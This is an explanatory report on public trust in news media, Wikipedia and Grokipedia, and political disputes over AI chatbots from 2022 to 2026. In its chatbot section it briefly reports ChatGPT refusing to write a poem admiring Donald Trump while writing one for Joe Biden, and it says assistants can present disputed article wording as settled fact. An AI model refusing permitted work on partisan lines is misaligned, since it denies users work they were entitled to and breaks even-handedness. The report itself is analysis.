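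Most of these effects had faded two months after the payments stopped, and the viewers had largely gone back to Fox. So even committed partisans will change their views when they hear facts they had been missing, but they seldom seek those facts out. CNN has its own slant, and the experiment can't show what would happen if both sides watched a single neutral programme.

### Views the networks left out

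Howard K. Smith, a CBS correspondent, was in Birmingham, Alabama, in May 1961 when a mob beat the Freedom Riders, civil rights activists who were challenging segregation on buses, while the police stayed away. Smith wanted to end a documentary on the city with a line usually credited to Edmund Burke, that evil triumphs when good men do nothing, but CBS cut it. Smith kept pressing the point, and by the end of that year William Paley, who ran the network, had got rid of him for "editorializing". Matthews notes that Smith could have said the same things without trouble a few years later, because opinion had changed in the country and in the newsrooms. The networks' neutrality followed mainstream opinion, which in 1961 held that segregation was a question with two respectable sides.

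Black viewers in the South often did not see everything the networks broadcast. In 1955, WLBT, a station in Jackson, Mississippi, cut away from an NBC programme when the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall appeared, and blamed the interruption on cable trouble. Nearly half the people in the area it served were Black.

Many white Southerners thought the networks were on the side of the civil rights movement, and by the end of the 1960s conservatives elsewhere had a similar complaint. On 3 November 1969 President Richard Nixon spoke to the nation about Vietnam, and network commentators criticized the address as soon as it ended. Ten days later, Vice-President Spiro Agnew gave a speech about television news in Des Moines, which all three networks carried live. Agnew said that about a dozen people decided what 40 or 50 million Americans would learn each night, and that these people lived in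 New York and Washington and mostly talked to each other. He called them "a tiny, enclosed fraternity of privileged men elected by no one".

Agnew's credibility attack was self-interested, but he had a point about concentration, and critics on the left made much the same point when they objected to the networks' reliance on officials. Agnew said he did not want censorship, but television stations needed federal licences, which gave the government a means of pressure that it lacked against newspapers. The chairman of the FCC had already asked the networks for transcripts of what their commentators had said about Nixon, and associates of Nixon later challenged the licences of two Florida stations that belonged to the *Washington Post*.

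### The Fairness Doctrine

From 1949 the FCC required every station to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them. This rule, the Fairness Doctrine, did not require equal time for each side, though a separate law gave rival candidates equal opportunities to appear. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969 in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*, reasoning that because frequencies were scarce, licence-holders had obligations to the people who could not get a licence.

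The doctrine did help some people whom broadcasters had ignored. The United Church of Christ monitored WLBT and complained to the FCC that the station presented only the segregationist side. After a long court fight, the station's owners lost their licence.

The Fairness Doctrine was supposed to make broadcasting acceptable to both sides, but politicians also used it against their opponents. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) how Democrats in the Kennedy and Johnson years had organised complaints against conservative radio stations. One of those involved told Friendly that the plan was "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found conservative programmes too expensive to carry.

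The fairness doctrine also gave stations a reason to avoid controversial subjects, since they seldom got complaints for ignoring a subject but might have to give away airtime for replies if they covered it. The FCC cited this effect when it dropped the doctrine in August 1987, two months after President Ronald Reagan vetoed a bill to write it into law.

Rush Limbaugh's radio show went national the next year, and talk formats spread quickly on AM radio. Repeal probably helped, but music was also moving to FM, and satellites had made national shows cheap to distribute. The doctrine is an even weaker explanation for Fox News, because it governed over-the-air stations and Fox is a cable channel. To cover Fox, the FCC would have had to extend the rule to cable and then defend it in court without the argument that frequencies are scarce.

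### "The most trusted man in America"

Walter Cronkite read the CBS Evening News from 1962 to 1981, and people still call him the most trusted man in America. The title comes mainly from a 1972 poll in which Oliver Quayle's firm asked people in 18 states how much they trusted various public figures. Nearly all of the figures were politicians, and Cronkite was the only newscaster. He scored 73%, ahead of "the average senator" at 67% and Senator Edmund Muskie at 61%. CBS used the result heavily in its publicity.

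The poll found that people trusted Cronkite somewhat more than they trusted politicians, but it could not show that they trusted him more than other newsreaders. According to later accounts, a 1974 survey that did compare newscasters ranked him fourth, behind John Chancellor, Harry Reasoner and Howard K. Smith.

Cronkite's influence on events is also easy to exaggerate. Gallup found in October 1967 that more Americans called the Vietnam War a mistake than did not. Cronkite told viewers in February 1968 that the war would probably end in stalemate, and many people remember this as the moment when the country turned against the war.

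### Trust in the media since the 1970s

A better measure is Gallup's question about how much trust people have in newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% of Americans answered a great deal or a fair amount, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* (2025). Agnew's speech came before the first of these polls, so nobody can say whether it lowered trust, but most people still had at least a fair amount afterwards. The figure fell to 53% in 1997, 44% in 2004 and 28% in September 2025, the lowest on record. A year later it had recovered to about a third. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the rise mainly to Republicans.

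The party figures for 2026 come from *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026), and those for 2022 come from Gallup's *Americans' Trust In Media Remains Near Record Low*. The last column shows the chance, calculated as before, that a randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican both trust the media.

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Both trust |
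|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 32% | 51% | 14% | 7% |
| 2018 | 45% | 76% | 21% | 16% |
| 2022 | 34% | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 2025 | 28% | 51% | 8% | 4% |
| 2026 | 33% | 50% | 22% | 11% |

Overall trust in the media rose by only 5 points between 2025 and 2026, but the chance that a Democrat and a Republican both trust the media nearly tripled, because the gain came from Republicans, who had very little trust before. That chance was still lower than in 2018, at 11% compared with 16%. The gap between the parties shrank from 55 points to 28 over the same period, almost entirely because Democrats lost trust, while Republican trust was about the same.

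Even 11% probably overstates how often two such people share a source. Gallup asks about the media in general, so a Republican who says yes may be thinking of Fox while the Democrat is thinking of CNN. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 58% of Republicans had got news from Fox in the past month, and no other outlet reached 25% of them. Net trust differed by 85 points between the parties for both CNN and Fox, with Democrats trusting CNN more and Republicans trusting Fox more.

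The exception in that survey is the Weather Channel, which both parties trust and which had the highest net trust of all 48 outlets, at +50. Like AP's election calls, its forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. It also helps that neither party has much to gain from a particular forecast.

Gallup's results depend a good deal on the wording of its question. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) asked whether people have at least "some" trust in the information they get from national news organisations. In September 2026, 73% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans said they did, which would give a joint figure of about 37%. Many people evidently find the national news usable without considering it full, accurate and fair. Pew's question may be more relevant to settling a dispute over a particular fact.

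The end of the network era probably does not explain the whole decline, because trust had already dropped from 72% to 53% by 1997, when Fox News was a year old and few people had the internet at home. Gallup did not ask the question between 1976 and 1997, so we cannot tell whether the fall came with cable, with talk radio or before either.

Trust in many other institutions also fell. In 1964, about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do what was right most of the time. Ten years later only about a third did, although the three networks still had most of the audience. Confidence in Congress, banks and organised religion has also fallen since the 1970s. Whatever drove those declines may have lowered trust in the news too.

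Trust by age is another partial test of whether growing up in the network era left people with a lasting habit of trusting the news. Gallup found that 43% of Americans aged 65 and over trusted the media in 2023 to 2025, compared with 28% or less in every younger group. But in the early 2000s the age groups were about equal, and among Republicans today trust is low at every age, from 6% to 17%. Older Republicans lost trust even though they had watched the same newscasts as older Democrats.

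### Why did Republican trust rise in 2026?

The rise from 8% to 22% among Republicans is probably real. Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* (2025) reported that Gallup's 2025 poll had a sample of 1,000. About 300 of them would have been Republicans. With two samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 points, and the rise was twice that. Pew Research Center, with more than 5,000 respondents, also found a rise among Republicans, but only from 44% to 50%. Some of Gallup's jump may be a rebound from an unusually low reading, since 22% is barely above the highest reading of the previous decade.

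People may trust the news more when their own party is in power, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the recent changes in Republicans' trust. Pew's figure for Republicans rose from 40% in September 2024 to 53% in March 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. Pew researcher Elisa Shearer said it was hard to tell how much of that rise came from the change of administration, according to WKOA's *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources*. By September 2025, with Trump still president, Pew's figure had fallen to 44% and Gallup's had reached its record low.

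Changes at the outlets might have had some effect on trust. CBS got a new owner in 2025 and then a new editor-in-chief, Bari Weiss, whom many Democrats regard as friendly to the right. Democrats' net trust in CBS fell by 32 points between YouGov's 2025 and 2026 surveys. If similar changes had raised Republicans' trust in the news, the increase should have appeared in the same survey, but their average net trust across all outlets fell from −1 to −6. YouGov polled in May and Gallup in September, so opinion may have shifted over the summer. People may also rate "the media" differently from a list of named outlets.

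Republicans may also have become more confident in institutions generally. Gallup has reported a significant rise in their average confidence in major institutions, while Democrats' confidence fell to its lowest since 1979. Television news did not obviously benefit. In June 2026 Gallup found public confidence in television news and newspapers at historic lows, according to Bannister (2026), *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds*, on the conservative site NewsBusters.

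The White House's ban on CNN, MS NOW and Politico can't have caused the rise, because Gallup finished polling on 17 September, before the ban began. The rise could be short-lived, like the one in early 2025.

### The BBC

Britain also went from a few channels to hundreds, but Ofcom, the British media regulator, found in 2024 that about two-thirds of UK adults still got news from the BBC. The BBC draws most of its income from a licence fee on households that watch television, so it doesn't need to find a partisan niche, and its charter requires it to be impartial. Ofcom's impartiality rules also cover commercial broadcasters. The American audience broke up under different rules and incentives, so the increase in channels probably wasn't enough to split it on its own.

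The share of Britons who trust BBC News fell from 75% in 2018 to 55% in 2022, then recovered to about 60%, according to the Reuters Institute's annual surveys. Labour and Liberal Democrat voters trust it more than Conservatives do, and supporters of Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, trust it least. The BBC also has critics on the left, especially over its coverage of Gaza.

In November 2025 the *Daily Telegraph* published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC on editorial standards. It accused the BBC of bias on several subjects, including Gaza and transgender issues. The most damaging accusation was about an episode of the current affairs programme *Panorama*, broadcast a week before the 2024 American election. The editors had joined two parts of Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 that were more than 50 minutes apart, so that he seemed to tell his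 supporters, without a break, that he would walk with them to the Capitol and that they would "fight like hell".

The director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November. Trump's press secretary called the BBC "100% fake news". The BBC apologised to Trump for the edit but refused to pay compensation, and in December he sued it in Florida for up to $10 billion.

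The attack on the BBC worked partly because the complaint about the edit was correct. A smaller outlet could have made the same mistake with far less notice, but the BBC's critics already had years of grievances, and the government had to settle the terms of a new charter before the current one expires at the end of 2027. Some of the damage may have spread abroad. In YouGov's American survey of May 2026, net trust in the BBC had fallen in a year by 11 points among Democrats and by at least as much among Republicans, about twice the average fall for all outlets in each party. YouGov did not ask people why, so the *Panorama* edit is only a plausible cause.

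## Encyclopedias: from Britannica to Wikipedia and Grokipedia

An encyclopedia resembles an AI assistant more closely than a newscast does, because people usually open it to look something up. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which first appeared in Edinburgh in 1768, earned trust through named experts working under an editor, including Albert Einstein, who wrote an entry on space-time for the 1926 edition. Wikipedia, which Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started in 2001, lets almost anyone edit, usually under a pseudonym. Its readers must rely on published rules and on other people noticing mistakes.

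Wikipedia worked better than many people expected. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 pairs of science entries. They found about four errors in the average Wikipedia entry and three in Britannica's, though Britannica disputed the method. In a 2014 YouGov poll, 64% of Britons trusted Wikipedia's authors to tell the truth, compared with 83% for Britannica's authors and 61% for BBC journalists.

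It is harder to say how far Democrats and Republicans both accept Wikipedia, because there seems to be no equivalent for it of the yearly YouGov and Gallup polls that track Americans' trust in the news by party.

### How Wikipedia handles a disputed claim

When two editors disagree about a claim, the process runs roughly like this:

1. One editor adds the claim and another removes it. Under the verifiability policy, whoever wants to keep it has to cite a reliable published source. Editors may not rely on their own research, even if it is correct.
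2. They check whether the source is good enough. Wikipedia's "perennial sources" list summarises past arguments about the reliability of several hundred outlets. According to Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?*, AP and Reuters are green (generally reliable), the Daily Beast is yellow (no consensus), the Federalist and the Epoch Times are red (generally unreliable), and Breitbart is on a blacklist.
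3. If reliable sources disagree, the neutral point of view policy tells editors to attribute each position and give it space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. If the sources agree, the article can state the claim as fact.
4. Editors argue about the wording on the article's talk page, which anyone can read. They look for consensus, which is supposed to depend on the quality of the arguments as well as the number of people on each side. If they get stuck, they can ask other editors to comment.
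5. If they keep undoing each other's work, an administrator can lock the page or block them. The Arbitration Committee, a panel elected by editors, hears the most serious cases. It can ban people from a subject, but it judges their conduct and does not decide what the article should say.

Nobody issues a final ruling on the facts, so in principle an editor with a better source can reopen any question.

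Reason describes a dispute involving Betty Wills, a self-described centrist who edited Wikipedia's article on Donald Trump. News outlets had reported that Trump called Haiti and El Salvador "shithole" countries, and Wills wanted to add that two Republican senators who were in the room denied hearing it. An editor called Mr. X refused, because most reliable sources reported the remark as fact. After a later argument, Mr. X brought an arbitration case accusing Wills of repeatedly discrediting reliable sources, and Wikipedia banned Wills from editing the article.

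Reason tells this mostly from Wills's side, because Mr. X has left Wikipedia and the magazine had no way to reach him or her. Still, the case shows the importance of the second step, since agreeing on which outlets count as reliable settles much of what an article can include.

### Does open argument improve articles?

*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compares 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics from the June 2012 versions of Britannica and Wikipedia. It measures slant with 1,000 phrases that one party uses more than the other, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. An article's bias is the size of its slant, whichever party it favours.

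Britannica and Wikipedia both leaned toward Democratic phrasing, and Wikipedia leaned further. The difference in slant was significant in only four of 23 subject categories. Wikipedia was more Democratic than Britannica on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration. Much of the gap came from length. Wikipedia articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica articles 1,778, so Wikipedia's had more room for partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased than Britannica.

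Articles that editors had revised more often were closer to neutral, but the effect was small. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of 0.01, while doubling the length was associated with a rise of 0.02. An article that doubled in length would therefore need about four times as many revisions to keep the same level of bias. The average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions, which Greenstein and Zhu conclude was not enough to remove the bias. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, which covers their earlier work on 70,000 Wikipedia articles, reports that Wikipedia's political coverage had become more neutral mainly because newer articles were less biased, and that revising old ones contributed only slightly.

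Who does the revising may matter more. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied about 230,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. They measured an article's polarisation as the variance of its editors' scores, which is high when committed liberals and conservatives have both worked on it. Articles with more polarised editors were of higher quality, especially in politics.

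The main result is smaller than it sounds. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds that a political article belonged to a higher quality class by about 18.6, but a full unit is the most this scale allows. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the unit is the raw variance, a rise of 0.04 would multiply the odds by about 1.12.

The measures are rough too. The check of editors' scores against their party used answers from only 28 Americans and found a correlation of 0.35. An algorithm graded the articles on features of their text and did not check whether they were true or fair. Shi and colleagues also could not rule out that people who choose to work with opponents are simply better editors.

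Their evidence from talk pages makes the result more convincing because it suggests how disagreement could help. The most polarised third of teams discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least polarised third, but used a much more varied vocabulary. Polarised teams also argued at greater length, were less abusive and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. James Evans, one of the researchers, said in the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds* that without such policies discussions can turn toxic and quality can fall.

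Editors who disagree can also settle on a text that both sides accept. Greenstein and Zhu describe two camps on the gun control article who failed to persuade each other but agreed on how to express each point of view. This is close to what a common reference needs, since it lets people who still disagree at least agree on what they disagree about.

Arguments went worse when one side was much stronger. Editors told Shi and colleagues about lone objectors who took on like-minded groups, and these conflicts were more bitter and often ended in bans. In an extreme case, a small group of nationalists controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia for about a decade, although it had the same founding principles as other editions. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares it with neighbouring editions and treats the political divisions among the Serbian edition's editors as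 one of that edition's strengths. Open rules seem to work well only if people on more than one side use them.

### Sanger's and Rozado's objections

Sanger left Wikipedia in 2002 and has criticised it for years. He argues that its editors now write from a viewpoint he calls "GASP", for globalist, academic, secular and progressive. He wants Wikipedia to name its 62 most powerful editors, stop claiming consensus where there is none, and publish competing articles on the same subject. Wales told Reason that competing articles are a "terrible idea" because people who disagree need to work on the same article.

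The study of mixed editors supports Wales. Shi and colleagues think collaboration works partly because Wikipedia has one article per topic and, when they wrote, had no serious rival, so anyone who wanted to change what the public read had to deal with opponents. Separate articles would let each side avoid the other.

But the study doesn't refute Sanger's complaint that the editors are no longer politically mixed, because its data end in December 2016. Wills says editing changed noticeably after Trump entered politics in 2015. If conservatives have since left or lost their editing rights, articles may now benefit less from argument between editors.

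*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) offers more systematic evidence of slant. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, used software to judge whether the Wikipedia text around 1,628 politically loaded terms, mostly the names of public figures and organisations, was positive or negative. The names of right-leaning figures and organisations tended to appear in more negative text, and in text that suggested anger and disgust. The tendency was mild to moderate, and he did not find it for British MPs or American think tanks.

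The Signpost (2024), a newsletter by and for Wikipedia editors, pointed out that the conservative Manhattan Institute had published the report without peer review, but acknowledged that Rozado had published peer-reviewed work on related subjects. A more serious problem is that negative text is not necessarily biased. An accurate article about a politician convicted of fraud will contain many negative words. To show bias, Rozado would need an independent measure of how negative each article ought to be, and nobody has one. The pattern is still what one would expect if Sanger were right, and Greenstein and Zhu found a lean in the same direction.

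Critics are sometimes right about a particular article. Wales and Sanger both objected to "Gaza genocide", which stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide. Wales wrote that the article failed to meet Wikipedia's standards. The dispute took place in public on Wikipedia, where people who disagreed could try to change the text.

### The fight over source ratings

In 2025 the pressure on Wikipedia moved from individual articles to its rules. In April the Justice Department threatened the tax-exempt status of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, and accused it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda. In August two House Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened an inquiry into organised attempts to bias Wikipedia articles. In October Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the foundation about alleged left-wing bias, including in Wikipedia's source ratings. DiResta writes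 in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Republicans demanded the names of volunteer arbitrators and suggested that publicly funded academics were secretly steering articles.

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, argues that these critics care about the source ratings because search engines and chatbots learn from Wikipedia. Whoever decides which sources Wikipedia may use therefore also influences the answers those tools give. DiResta compares the campaign to one against Facebook in 2016, when conservatives accused the editors of its "Trending Topics" list of bias. Facebook fired the editors, and the list filled up with conspiracy theories. Wikipedia has no such team to fire, so its opponents have also started building replacements for it.

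This explains well why the fight is about sources, but it is little help in judging whether the ratings are fair. The list restricts many more right-wing outlets than left-wing ones. Sanger blames the editors' politics, while Wales says that the right has more low-quality outlets. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues gives Wales some support. It found that conservatives shared more low-quality news on social media even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the outlets. But it can't show that editors have rated any particular outlet correctly, or that they judge left-wing outlets as strictly as right-wing ones.

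Wikipedia's editors count the *New York Times* and NPR as reliable, but in YouGov's 2026 survey, net trust in them was 73 and 70 points higher, respectively, among Democrats than among Republicans. Even if these ratings were fair, a Republican who distrusts both outlets would have a reason to distrust an article that relies on them, however carefully its editors argued. The two parties agree about one outlet on the red list, the Daily Caller, which was the only outlet in the survey that members of both parties were more likely to distrust than trust.

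### Grokipedia

Elon Musk, who called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", launched a rival, Grokipedia, on 27 October 2025. His company's Grok model writes the articles. Readers can suggest corrections, but the site has no talk pages where they can argue about them. Grokipedia opened with 885,279 entries, about 12% as many as the English Wikipedia.

Grokipedia took many of its entries straight from Wikipedia, the site it was meant to replace. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia's entries within three days of its launch. They split each article into short overlapping passages and used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then scored how similar the matching passages from the two sites were, with 1 as the highest possible score.

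- About 56% of entries carried a notice that they adapted Wikipedia's text under its open licence. Their average similarity to the Wikipedia version was 0.90.
- The other entries averaged 0.77. Some of these were copies too. The entry on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's text, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996", without saying where it came from.
- Entries on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial averaged 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the rest. About 93% of them had no licence notice.

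These scores measure similarity of meaning, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the words are the same. A small change, such as one loaded adjective, can alter the impression a passage gives with little effect on the score.

Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared the sources, using the ratings of Wikipedia's own editors:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
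| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, among entries without the licence notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's standards is somewhat unfair, and most sources have no rating. But a separate set of ratings, which combines several experts' scores, gave a similar result. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia also cited about a thousand conversations between Grok and users of X. One claim near the start of its article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt came from a chat in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

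Some of the differences favour Grokipedia. Its 100 most-cited websites included 19 academic ones, compared with two for Wikipedia, which relies more on news outlets. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of Wikimedia, though the study was independent of it.

Later research found a similar split. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, *PNAS*, 2026) compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. The two versions were nearly the same in 34% of pairs and clearly different in 66%. Copies were probably less common in this sample than in Grokipedia as a whole because heavily edited pages are more often about prominent or disputed subjects.

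The rewritten entries were longer and harder to read, and had 21 references per 1,000 words compared with Wikipedia's 35. On average, their news sources were further to the right than Wikipedia's, although many entries moved left and the sources overall still leaned left. The shift was largest in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. Mohammadi and Yasseri rated outlets by the politics of the people who share them on social media, so their method measures a source's audience more than an article's content.

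*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo et al., 2026) analysed the text of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on six divisive topics. Its classifier rated most articles on both sites as left-leaning, but placed Grokipedia's somewhat to the right of Wikipedia's on every topic. With only six pairs of articles, this is suggestive at best, and the classifier is questionable because it labelled as left-leaning a sentence that gave the number of people killed in the Sandy Hook school shooting and mentioned the public outrage that followed.

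Most of this work concerns Grokipedia's first version. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026) audits the next version, whose articles on politicians were less than half as long. Four AI models rated articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world, on a scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. They rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's.

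Even Grok found slightly more bias in Grokipedia. The models differed greatly in strictness, with Claude rating 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. Vlahos and colleagues did not check these ratings against those of human readers. They took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia, but removing it from the instructions for a sample of articles changed few of the answers.

The audit suggests that the two encyclopedias favour different politicians. Grokipedia's coverage was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia's was more favourable to politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration. A politician's ideology explained about 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings, but only 6% in Wikipedia's. Both sites may be slanted, as their critics say, but a politician's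 views seem to affect coverage more on Grokipedia.

Grokipedia can still do better than Wikipedia on a particular article. Reason magazine judged Grokipedia's article on Trump to be more neutral than Wikipedia's because it included his achievements alongside his bankruptcies and controversies.

So far, Grokipedia has mostly copied Wikipedia's material on subjects few people dispute and rewritten its material on contested ones. Readers of the two sites will usually get the same facts about a power station or a minor historical figure, but they may get different accounts of media bias or racism in the United States. A common reference would be most useful on the contested subjects. Articles tend to be most similar in their opening paragraphs, so people who read only those will notice less difference.

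A rival may also weaken Wikipedia. If conservatives unhappy with Wikipedia move to Grokipedia, Wikipedia's editors will become less politically mixed. Those who move will not argue with one another over the text, because Grok writes it. DiResta found two false claims in the Grokipedia entry about her work, reported them to the chatbot, and waited about two weeks for it to fix them. On Wikipedia, she could have presented her evidence to other people and appealed if they refused.

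### How many people use each site

Grokipedia's direct influence is probably small. The English Wikipedia had roughly 7 billion page views from people in October 2025. In November, PCMag reported that traffic to Grokipedia had fallen sharply after an initial surge. Vlahos and colleagues wrote in 2026 that its traffic was still not comparable to Wikipedia's. Tech Policy Press warned against exaggerating Grokipedia's power and urged researchers to find out who uses it.

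Grokipedia was built to cover what people look up. The articles it shared with Wikipedia at launch accounted for about 69% of the English Wikipedia's page views that month, so most of Wikipedia's readers could switch without often finding a page missing.

### How disputes reach assistants' answers

Assistants draw on Wikipedia in two main ways, the first of which is training. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a well-documented example. Wikipedia made up less than 1% of the text OpenAI had collected, but the company gave it extra weight, so it supplied about 3% of the text used in training. A change to an article affects what assistants learn this way only when a company trains a new model.

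The second is search. Many assistants look up web pages while answering a question and summarise what they find. A new edit to Wikipedia or a new claim in Grokipedia can therefore soon appear in an answer. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2, then the latest model in ChatGPT, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to a little over a dozen questions. The citations came up on more obscure questions, where a reader is less likely to notice a mistake, but not when the newspaper asked directly about some subjects on which Grokipedia was known to be unreliable, such as media bias against Trump.

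Rozado thinks Wikipedia's slant passes into AI models, and reports finding some of the same associations in OpenAI's models. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the models also learn from newspapers and books that may share that slant. The Manhattan Institute (2024) warned that AI could amplify Wikipedia's biases as well as repeat them.

People who read an assistant's answer usually see less of the disagreement over a topic than people who read Wikipedia. A Wikipedia article may carry a notice that editors dispute its neutrality, and its talk page shows who objected and why. An assistant can leave this out and state the article's current wording as fact. It may also combine that wording with text from other sites, so a reader who thinks the answer is wrong will not know which page to correct.

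Wikipedia also depends on visitors, because some of them become editors. The Wikimedia Foundation said in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it attributed partly to AI tools and search engines that answer questions directly. If fewer people visit, fewer will join the arguments that seem to have improved its political articles, and assistants will have a worse source to draw on.

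## Political disputes over chatbots, 2022 to 2026

People began testing ChatGPT's politics within weeks of its release in November 2022. That winter David Rozado gave it 15 political quizzes, and 14 of them placed it on the left. Early in 2023 users found that it would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but refused to write one admiring Donald Trump. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, admitted that ChatGPT had "shortcomings around bias".

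Other models varied in their political leanings. Researchers at three universities asked 14 language models about subjects such as feminism and democracy and plotted the answers on a political compass, a chart with one axis for economic views and one for social views. OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the most left-wing and libertarian answers, and Meta's LLaMA gave the most right-wing and authoritarian ones, according to *AI language models are rife with political biases* (2023).

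Political bias in chatbots drew far more attention in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew Nazi soldiers and American Founding Fathers as people of several races. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people for several months. As with the BBC's *Panorama* edit, the critics had found a real mistake, and it strengthened their broader charge that Google had built its politics into the product.

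### The federal order of July 2025

The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives the text of an order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It cites the Gemini images as one of its reasons. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market, so it covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Those models must meet two principles:

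- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

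A vendor can comply with the second principle by disclosing its instructions to the model, so even an openly partisan assistant might qualify. But DEI is the only dogma the order names, and the order defines it to include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Whether and where these exist is partly a question of fact, so an agency could find that an answer satisfies the first principle but violates the second.

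The rules that carry out the order have changed several times:

- In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies what to require. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves.
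- In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a stricter contract clause. The government could test a model at any time without disclosing its benchmarks in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the draft, as Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported.
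- The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October. It drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks vendors only for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time. A formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.
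- On 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates that keep both of the order's principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory, though buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

Although none of this directly governs what the public sees, a company that sells the same model to the government and the public has a reason to make it acceptable to the government. Brookings looked for such an effect in late 2025 by giving seven chatbots the political quizzes that Rozado had used about a year earlier. Of the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right.

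On 1 December 2026 Vice President JD Vance accused the people building AI of pushing their politics on users. Molloy (2026) replied in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Vance had overlooked Elon Musk, the one owner who has been caught doing so. Some on the left also have complaints, and activists started a "QuitGPT" campaign in early 2026, partly over political donations from the AI industry.

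### Action by other governments

Some governments have challenged particular chatbot answers. In February 2024, Gemini told a user in India that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. It gave more guarded replies about other leaders. A minister said the answer about Modi broke Indian law. On 1 March, the government told companies to get its permission before offering undertested AI models to the public, but dropped the requirement two weeks later after startups protested.

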